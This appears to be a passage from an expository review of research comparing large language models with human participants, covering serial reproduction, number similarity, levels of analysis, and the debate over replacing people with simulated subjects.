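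Liu and colleagues warn that opinions vary less among language models than among people, and say it is essential to combine simulations with human samples. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025), which Marjieh co-authored, describes an experiment in which models predicted how people would choose between gambles. The models predicted highly rational choices, but people's actual choices were much less rational.

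### Passing patterns and tones along a chain

Ratings and predictions show how a model answers a question that a researcher has framed. Serial reproduction, which the psychologist Frederic Bartlett introduced in 1932, leaves more room for a participant's own expectations. As in the game of telephone, one person sees something and reproduces it from memory, the next person reproduces that version, and so on. People fill gaps in memory with what they expect, so the material drifts towards their expectations.

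In *Comparing Abstraction in Humans and Large Language Models Using Multimodal Serial Reproduction*, Kumar, Marjieh and colleagues (2024) passed grids of 49 red and white squares along two types of chain. In the visual chains, each person saw a grid for five seconds and then redrew it. In the mixed chains, one person described the grid in words and the next drew a grid from that description. The 348 participants produced 100 chains of each type, with ten visual steps in each, and GPT-4 did the same.

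The reasoning behind this design is Bayesian. Someone who sees a grid x infers an underlying pattern μ with probability p(μ|x), which is proportional to p(x|μ) · p(μ). The prior, p(μ), is how likely the person thinks each pattern is before seeing the grid. If everyone shares the same prior and picks patterns with probability p(μ|x), a long enough chain will produce each pattern as often as the prior predicts, whatever the starting grid. Descriptions bring in a second prior, for patterns that people infer from words. If the two priors are the same, adding descriptions doesn't change how often each pattern appears in the long run, so if mixed and visual chains differ in these frequencies, the priors must differ.

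People's grids differed between the two types of chain. Mixed chains often produced checkerboards, stripes and squares, while visual chains produced patterns that are harder to put into words. Grids from the mixed chains were also simpler on three measures of complexity. GPT-4's grids were easy to describe in both types of chain, and adding words simplified them less than it simplified people's grids. This difference was statistically significant on all three measures, though only just on one (p = 0.044). Kumar and colleagues conclude that vision and language are more separable in people than in GPT-4.

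However, the visual task differed: people had to remember the grid, while GPT-4 was shown the image and told to transcribe it into ones and zeros as accurately as possible. A model with good vision would have passed on the same grid every time, but GPT-4's grids changed more from step to step than people's did. Kumar and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may rely more on language, but it may simply have been bad at reading grids, and a model that reads them better could give quite different results. They also note that their chains were short and their images very simple.

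In *Characterizing Similarities and Divergences in Conversational Tones in Humans and LLMs*, Huang, van Rijn and colleagues (2024) adapted the chain to conversational tone. One participant names the tone of a sentence, such as "polite", and another sees only that word and writes a new sentence in that tone. People and GPT-4 ran separate chains, each yielding 4,500 labelled sentences.

People's most common label was "grateful", at 4%, whereas GPT-4 used "excited" for 25% of its sentences. The researchers measured the variety of labels by their entropy, which was 5.48 bits for people and 3.10 bits for GPT-4. These values are equivalent to choosing evenly among about 45 tones for people and about 9 for GPT-4.

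When people and GPT-4 instead rated how well 40 given tones fitted 80 given sentences, their results were much more alike. The researchers counted two tones as similar if their ratings rose and fell together across the sentences. The similarity matrices for people and GPT-4 correlated at 0.81, and positive and negative tones formed separate groups in both. Agreement on individual tones ranged from 0.89 for "joyful" to 0.30 for "proud". The similarity matrices alone would not have shown how narrow GPT-4's own choice of tones was.

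GPT-4 also repeatedly gave the same answer when the researchers asked it directly how similar two tones were. Its reliability was therefore 0.98, compared with 0.65 for people, but this shows only that it was consistent. Huang and colleagues tested one model and didn't vary the prompt or the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, so a different setup might have produced more varied answers.

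### Numbers as quantities and as strings of digits

Similarity ratings can also show that a model differs from people even when its answers are correct. Digits in text can represent a quantity or just a string of characters. For example, 911 can mean one more than 910, or it can be a phone number. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked whether models judge the similarity of two numbers by comparing them as quantities or as strings.

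Edit distance treats numbers as strings and counts the fewest digit insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one into the other. Changing 785 into 685 takes one replacement and changing it into 791 takes two, so 685 is closer by this measure. Logarithmic distance treats numbers as quantities and reflects the psychological finding that people represent large numbers less precisely than small ones. The formula is d = 1 − exp(−|log x − log y|), with a tiny constant added to each number to handle zero. For positive numbers, d is almost exactly one minus the smaller number divided by the larger.

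| Pair | Edit distance | Logarithmic distance |
|---|---|---|
| 785 and 685 | 1 | 0.127 |
| 785 and 791 | 2 | 0.008 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.500 |
| 101 and 102 | 1 | 0.010 |

Six models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3, Mixtral 8x22B and two sizes of Llama 3.1) rated the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999, a million comparisons per model. All six treat each of these numbers as a single token, or unit of text, so differences in how the models split up numbers can't explain the results. The researchers then measured how much of the variance in the ratings the two distances explained. They repeated the test with each number inside int() or str(), which mark a value as an integer or a string in Python.

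| Prompt | Both distances | Logarithmic only | Edit only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain number | 72.6% | 61% | 21% |
| int() | 72% | 65% | 16% |
| str() | 62% | 41% | 31% |

For unlabeled numbers, edit distance added about 12 percentage points to what logarithmic distance already explained. The labels moved the ratings in the expected directions, but both kinds of similarity still affected the ratings under either label. Even with the str() label, logarithmic distance explained more than edit distance did.

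The study had no human participants, which weakens the comparison with people. "Similar" is ambiguous, and a person might reasonably say that 100 and 200 look alike. When the researchers asked GPT-4o about closeness instead, its ratings reflected numerical value more, but the digit patterns remained.

They found the same mixture inside the smaller Llama model, Llama-3.1-8b. They trained two linear probes, which are simple formulas that estimate a quantity from a model's internal activity. The number probe's output correlated at 0.92 with logarithmic distance and 0.39 with edit distance. The string probe's output correlated at 0.65 with edit distance and 0.53 with logarithmic distance. The two distances correlate at 0.27 with each other, so even perfect probes would show some overlap. Beyond that overlap, the number probe picks up fairly little string information, but the string probe picks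 up a lot of numerical information.

In the last experiment, each problem had a right answer. A model had to choose between two test tubes of a compound given a target concentration. For example, the target might be 785 parts per million and the tubes might contain 685 and 791. The smaller Llama model chose the wrong tube in 36.86% of the three-digit problems, the larger one in 11.38%, and GPT-4o in 0.02%. With five digits, the error rates rose to 47.03%, 19.04% and 0.41%.

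The smaller Llama model's errors may not come mainly from comparing numbers as strings of digits. Every problem pitted shared digits against numerical closeness, and guessing would produce 50% errors, so a confused model would look much like one that compared strings. Marjieh and colleagues point out that a preference for whichever tube came first wouldn't explain why errors increased with longer numbers. General difficulty with longer numbers could explain the increase, though.

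The similarity ratings also predicted these choices poorly. Edit distance alone explained about 36% of the variance in GPT-4o's ratings and only 11% in the larger Llama model's, yet GPT-4o made almost no errors and the Llama model made many. GPT-4o evidently used digits only when the question was vague.

Marjieh and colleagues conclude that "there are still meaningful differences" in how humans and large language models conceive of numbers. All six models date from 2024, and the test-tube prompt told them to give only a number, which left no room for visible reasoning. The researchers deferred testing reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Such models might well avoid the errors, which would make them more accurate but not necessarily more like people. In the work on gambles that Ku and colleagues describe, models chose noisily when they answered directly and almost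 completely rationally when they reasoned first.

### Matching answers and matching mechanisms

*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* contains the fullest discussion in Marjieh's co-authored work of what comparisons between models and people can establish. Its main aim is to explain language models with methods from cognitive science, rather than to explain people with the models. The framework comes from the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished three levels for studying an information-processing system: the problem it solves (the computational level), the representations and steps it uses (the algorithmic level), and the physical parts that implement them (the implementation level).

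Language models are trained to solve the problem of predicting text, which can lead them to make errors very unlike people's. A person who can count to 30 can also count to 29, but when GPT-4 counted the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 and 17% of the time if it was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in text.

Similarity judgments belong to the algorithmic level, where Ku and colleagues say such judgments can strongly constrain what a representation looks like. Shared mistakes can be especially informative, since many different methods give the right answer but fewer produce the same errors. Models that take images easily find an object that stands out by a single feature. When the target is distinguished only by a combination of features, such as colour and shape, they do worse as the scene gets more crowded. People show a similar pattern, and Ku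 and colleagues take this as a sign that both people and models represent objects using shared features that interfere with one another when processed together.

Direct answers can also mislead, because companies train models to give acceptable ones. GPT-4 advised against stereotyping when asked whether women are bad at management, but it often gave "wedding" to Julia and "management" to Ben when asked to match words with the two names. A wrong answer doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability, since the wording of the question may have caused the error.

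Finding a human-like pattern inside a network doesn't show that the network uses it. Ku and colleagues argue that researchers have to intervene, for example by replacing the activity at one point in the network and checking whether the behaviour changes. The probes in the number study only read the Llama model's activity. Marjieh and colleagues leave open whether changing that activity could make the model switch from treating 785 as a string to treating it as a quantity.

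## The dispute over replacing human participants, 2023–2026

While Marjieh and his co-authors were measuring how closely models match people on particular tasks, other researchers were arguing about whether models could replace human participants in studies. Marjieh did not help write any of the main papers on either side, but his results bear on much of the disagreement.

### Simulated voters and moral judgments

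The case for silicon subjects began with political surveys. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) wrote a short first-person backstory for each participant in the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of US voters. Each backstory gave traits such as race, age, church attendance and party. GPT-3 then completed a sentence like "In 2016, I voted for", and the researchers counted a Republican vote if the model gave the Republican candidate a probability above one half.

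The backstories correct for online writers not being typical of voters. A group's overall vote is the sum of P(V|B) · P(B) over all backgrounds, where V is a vote and B is a background. Argyle and colleagues took P(B), how common each background is, from the survey. They used GPT-3 only for P(V|B), how people of that background vote, so the method works only if GPT-3 estimates P(V|B) correctly.

GPT-3's simulated votes matched people's reported votes 85% of the time for 2012, 87% for 2016 and 89% for 2020, even though its training data ended in 2019. However, the backstories included each person's party, which makes strong partisans' votes easy to guess. Agreement was 97% for strong partisans, but only 59%, 62% and 53% in the three elections for independents who leaned towards neither party. Argyle and colleagues reply that political scientists expect these voters to be especially hard to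 predict.

The paper claims that simulated answers match those of groups, not individuals, and sets four criteria for a match. The generated text must pass for human writing, let readers infer the backstory given to the model, follow naturally from that backstory, and show the same relations between ideas, demographics and behaviour as human data. Researchers should establish that a model meets these criteria on a given topic before relying on its answers, for instance to pilot a questionnaire. Marjieh's sensory results support this requirement, because models that did very well on pitch did poorly on timbre with the same kind of prompt.

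Dillion, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI language models replace human participants?*, reported an even higher score. After GPT-3.5 had seen 16 scenarios as examples, its ratings of 464 other moral scenarios correlated at 0.95 with average human ratings. The researchers checked that it had not memorised the answers, but they still call the result "just one anecdote". The scenarios ranged from stealing a parking space to saving someone from a car, which makes a high correlation easier to reach, because a model that could only sort good deeds from minor and serious wrongs would score well.

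Dillion and colleagues think models are most useful when judgments depend on obvious features such as intention and harm, the task is verbal, the research is at an early or supporting stage, and the population is Western and English-speaking. GPT-3.5 differed from people where intuitions compete. For example, people condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, but GPT-3.5 did not. Dillion and colleagues say that any one model can act as "only a single participant", because it tends to reduce many people's judgments to one typical opinion. This matters little for Marjieh's similarity maps, which researchers make from average ratings anyway, but it rules out most research on how people differ.

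Harding, D'Alessandro and colleagues replied in *AI language models cannot replace human research participants* (2023) that the proposed uses only supplement people. They argued that generating hypotheses never involved participants, and that corroborating human data requires human data. Piloting a question is partly a way to find out whether it confuses people, and a fluent model won't be confused in the same places.

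They also argue that when a model gives a surprising answer to a new scenario, only new human data can settle whether the answer reveals something about people or the model misinterpreted the scenario. In Marjieh's study, for example, GPT-4 overused turquoise when naming colours, and this was recognisable as a mistake only because people had named the same colour samples.

Harding and colleagues add that moral opinions change, as American attitudes towards LGBT issues did in the 2000s, while training text reflects the past. This objection is much weaker for perception, where Marjieh's group could still use colour ratings from 1954.

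### Whose answers, and how varied

In *Measuring Alignment between Human and Artificial Intelligence with Representational Similarity Analysis*, Ogg and Wolmetz (2024) tested how well models reproduce differences between people. They created simulated participants by giving the model a title and surname, such as Ms. Garcia or Dr. Kim, and had each participant rate the similarity of pairs drawn from 67 words. GPT-4's average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.70 with the human averages, compared with 0.46 for GPT-3.5.

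But GPT-4's simulated participants agreed with one another too much, even though the researchers had raised the temperature to encourage variety. No model reproduced both the typical level of agreement between two people and the range of agreement across pairs. Huang and colleagues had found that GPT-4's choice of conversational tones was similarly narrow. A title and a surname give a model little information about a participant, so fuller descriptions might make its answers more varied.

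*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes a test on the European Social Survey in which adding one detail, a country label, raised the median correlation between simulated and real country averages from −0.03 to 0.52. That is a large improvement, but a correlation of 0.52 accounts for only 27% of the variance, and the results differed substantially from question to question.

Mohammad Atari and colleagues compared how moral values relate to one another in a sample from 19 nations and in 1,000 GPT responses. According to Medical Xpress's *Should AI be used in psychological research?* (2024), they caution against replacing participants because models can't capture the variation between cultures. Marjieh's colour-naming experiment is a partial counterexample. GPT-4 reproduced the Russian distinction between two kinds of blue, but many languages have far less text online than Russian.

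M. J. Crockett and Lisa Messeri are concerned with the choice of tasks as well as people. In *AI Surrogates and Illusions of Generalizability in Cognitive Science* (2025), they argue that simulated participants seem to offer a way to widen research but could narrow it, while leaving scientists believing that their findings apply more generally than they do. Researchers have a strong financial incentive to use models. Nautilus' *Why Are We Using Machines to Study Our Inner Lives?* (2026) mentions exploratory research that cost $2,125 with models, against an estimated $375,000 with people.

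They argue that researchers can check a model only against existing human data, which come mostly from simple tasks on a computer. Good scores on those tasks encourage more research of the same kind, and behaviour that can't be studied on a computer gets less attention. Marjieh's studies also have this problem, because their participants mostly rated, named or described things at a computer.

Crockett (2026), in *Making Automation Work for Social Scientists*, recommends open models because companies can change a proprietary model without notice and OpenAI doesn't disclose its training data. Changing versions can affect results. In the study of multilingual text that Marjieh co-authored, GPT-4 Turbo did worse than the older GPT-3.5 Turbo on the sentiment of English tweets.

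A reply, *AI Tools Can Enhance, Not Threaten, Generalizability*, accepts the critique but argues that it conflates using models to replace participants with using them to make it easier to study a wider range of people. Marjieh's caption method falls in the second category because people still supply the descriptions.

Validating a model against known results can also be circular. *Validating language models as study participants* criticises papers that replicate some human results with a model and then recommend it for the whole domain. A match with known results shows that the model works where human data already exist and the model isn't needed. Using it on a new question requires assuming that the question resembles the old ones. Marjieh's newly collected pitch ratings rule out memorised answers, but they don't justify that assumption for, say, chords. A small human sample on the new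 question would test the assumption directly, in line with Marjieh and colleagues' advice to benchmark models.

*The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) compares 252 ways of simulating people's answers to two psychological scales. It finds that arbitrary but reasonable choices of model, settings and prompt can change how faithful the simulation appears. A researcher who tries several versions and reports only the best one will overstate how closely the simulated answers match human ones.

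### Replicating experiments

Predicting an experiment's outcome differs from predicting an average rating, because the researcher wants to know what changes when the conditions change. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022), an early attempt, simulated classic studies including the Milgram experiment, in which participants believed they were giving another person electric shocks. On general-knowledge questions, larger models simulated people no better than smaller ones, and if anything worse.

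*Can AI replace human subjects?* describes a much larger test, with GPT-4 as the participant in 154 experiments from leading social science journals. The experiments contained 618 main effects, where one factor changes the outcome, and 138 interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another. Ziyan Cui, Ning Li and Huaikang Zhou published the final study in *Nature Computational Science* in 2025, and researchers now cite it, among other work, as evidence that models can reproduce classic effects.

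*Recalibrating the Compass* (2025) reviews a similar project in media psychology. Claude 3.5 simulated more than 19,000 people and reproduced 76% of main effects but only 68% of all 133 effects, so it reproduced the others less often. In simulations of field experiments, accuracy was strong overall but varied for interventions involving gender, culture or identity.

Such counts can make models look more human than they are, because even a trivial difference can become statistically significant when simulated participants vary too little. Psychologists often express an effect as d = (M<sub>1</sub> − M<sub>2</sub>)/s, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. Suppose a warning label lowers people's ratings by half a point and s is 1, so that d = 0.5. If a model predicts the same half point but its simulated participants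 vary only a quarter as much, d becomes 2. With 20 participants per group, the human effect would usually not be statistically significant, while the simulated one almost always would be.

*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) shows this gap between effects and distributions in operations management, the study of how businesses run. It tested eleven models on nine laboratory experiments. The largest Qwen model reproduced seven of the nine results at a strict significance level, while a much smaller one failed to reproduce six. As the title indicates, the models were worse at reproducing the distribution of people's answers.

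Newer models haven't removed the problem. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compares a quick and a slow way of simulating survey respondents with GPT-5.4. The quick way was at least as good, but answers from both differed meaningfully from those of real people.

The most favourable results come from market research. *Answering the persona, not the person* describes a method in which a model writes a free-text reaction to a product, and embeddings are used to match that reaction to the closest point on a rating scale. Across 57 surveys of personal-care products with 9,300 human responses, the method ranked products by purchase intent at about 90% of the reliability people show when they answer twice. Validation against past results is most convincing in cases like this, where the products are similar and human data are plentiful. Like Marjieh's early work, the method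 uses embeddings to turn text into a psychological measurement.

### Centaur

Another approach is to train a model directly on human behaviour. Centaur, which appeared in *Nature* in 2025, is an existing language model trained further on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology studies. Griffiths was among the paper's authors, but Marjieh was not. According to Nautilus, Centaur closely predicted people's responses in experiments that were not in its training data, and its creators hope it will contribute to a unified theory of cognition.

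Nautilus reports that Centaur treated cutting off an elder's beard "to shame him" as morally equivalent to cutting it off "to shave him". The two phrases differ by one letter, but most people would judge the acts very differently. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, also warn against assuming that models can replace participants.

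One pair of sentences can reveal a failure that ordinary test data can miss, but not how often Centaur fails. In most experiments, scenarios with similar wording also have similar meanings, so a model can do well by relying on either. Marjieh's number study avoided this problem by setting two such cues, shared digits and closeness in value, against each other.

Centaur's breadth still counts in its favour. In *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) cite the model as an example of how covering many tasks makes a chance match with human behaviour less likely.

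### Similar effects and different errors

In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 54 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with published human data on 13 standard psychological tasks. One was the n-back task, in which a participant sees a series of letters and says whether each one matches the letter two places earlier. Both people and models wrongly reported a match more often for lures, letters that match a different nearby position, than for ordinary letters. Researchers who checked only the direction of this effect would call the models human-like.

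The errors themselves were quite different. The table gives averages across people and models.

| Measure | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| N-back: false alarms on ordinary letters | 7% | 33% |
| Stroop: extra errors when a colour word conflicts with the colour to be named | 5 points | 37 points |
| Nine digits repeated correctly | 33% | 75% |
| Three digits repeated correctly in reverse | 96% | 61% |
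| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers | 0.71 | 0.57 |

The last row is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. The probabilities the models assigned to their possible answers separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as people's reported confidence did. The information was therefore available in the models, but their stated confidence didn't reflect it. GPT-4's results in Marjieh and Huang's tone study likewise depended on whether it rated given tones or chose its own.

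Some of the differences come from the tasks. The people worked under time pressure and from memory, while the models had the earlier letters and digits in their input. Nobody tested people on the text versions. Hou and colleagues also did not test any closed models, and each model gave only one answer per step.

More capable models are not necessarily more human-like. Among the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, the extra Stroop errors fell almost to the human level. But on a task that required holding back a response, none of the nine made any false alarms, while people made them 21% of the time. On seven of the 13 tasks, over 70% of models differed from the human average by more than a typical person does, and larger models weren't consistently closer.

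In *COGGYM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran 258 experiments on everyday reasoning with 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026, including leading closed models. The authors include Griffiths and several of Marjieh's other collaborators, but not Marjieh. The best models explained on average 59% of the variance in human averages for text, 58% for images and 43% for video. Human reliability was 93%, 95% and 92%, respectively.

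When 521 new participants repeated 15 of the experiments, their averages explained 84% of the variance in the original averages, compared with 62% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so poor human data don't explain the gap. Gemini was also about as accurate as people in the 11 experiments with reported accuracy, which suggests it wasn't simply too rational. Fit varied greatly even between experiments in the same paper, so a good score on one moral or causal task is weak evidence about performance on another. Marjieh's uneven results across the senses had already suggested this.

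Wu and colleagues also found that a model's repeated answers were nearly identical, so they asked models to estimate the distribution of people's answers. A model used this way predicts the answers of a group instead of simulating one member, and a single prediction can include disagreement. On text, the best estimates differed from the human distribution by 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.05 between two halves of the participants.

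### From prediction to explanation

A model can predict behaviour well without explaining it. Nautilus compares an analogue clock with a digital one. They show the same time, but comparing only their displays would not reveal that they work differently.

People spend longer reading words they don't expect, so researchers predict reading times from surprisal, −log p(word | preceding words), which is high when a model assigns a word a low probability. The linguists Byung-Doh Oh and Tal Linzen, whose work Nautilus describes, note that before 2022, models that predicted text better also fitted reading times better. More powerful models have since fitted them less well. Some sentences are hard because they strain human working memory, and a model that can keep thousands of words available underestimates that difficulty.

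*Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* lists "interpreting alignment as explanation" as a mistake. Shah and colleagues agree that a match in behaviour is not enough to explain cognition, but they think models can still help if researchers state which theory they are testing and compare models designed to distinguish it from its rivals. They propose four stages: adapting the task, specifying a linking hypothesis, measuring the match with people, and comparing models. Their example is a reasoning puzzle, but Marjieh's pitch result, in which GPT-4's similarity ratings correlated at 0.92 with people's, also shows what each stage requires.

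A task adapted for a language model has to preserve what makes the original informative. In the pitch study, people heard tones, while the models read frequencies in hertz. The numbers preserve the ratios between tones, but they also let a model find octaves by simple arithmetic, which a listener doesn't need to do. Asking people to rate the written frequencies without hearing the tones would help show how much of the pattern comes from the numbers.

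A linking hypothesis is a claim about which part of a model's output or activity corresponds to which human measurement. Marjieh and colleagues prompted GPT-4 and treated the number it wrote as equivalent to a person's rating. Singh and Chopra instead compared distances inside the models with human similarity ratings, and found the human-like arrangement mainly in the middle layers. The apparent match therefore depends partly on where researchers look. Shah and colleagues recommend using several linking hypotheses.

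The pitch study's strongest evidence is the match between GPT-4's ratings and people's. The two correlated highly, and GPT-4's ratings also showed the octave effect, which would not appear in ratings based only on how far apart two tones are. But the study compared only averages, and Shah and colleagues want models to capture structured differences between people as well. For pitch, an obvious test would be whether a model can predict how trained musicians and novices differ.

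The study's comparison between models is its weakest part as an explanation, because the three GPT models differ in too many ways for a reader to tell from their scores which difference mattered. A simple formula combining pitch distance with a bonus for octaves would be a useful baseline, as LAB distance was for colour.

Researchers could also train two small open models that differ only in whether their training text includes music theory. If only the model trained on music theory showed the octave effect, explicit theory would be the likely source. If both showed it, ordinary writing about songs and instruments might be enough. To connect either result to human hearing, researchers would still have to test whether the same kind of learning could produce the effect in people who have never read about octaves.
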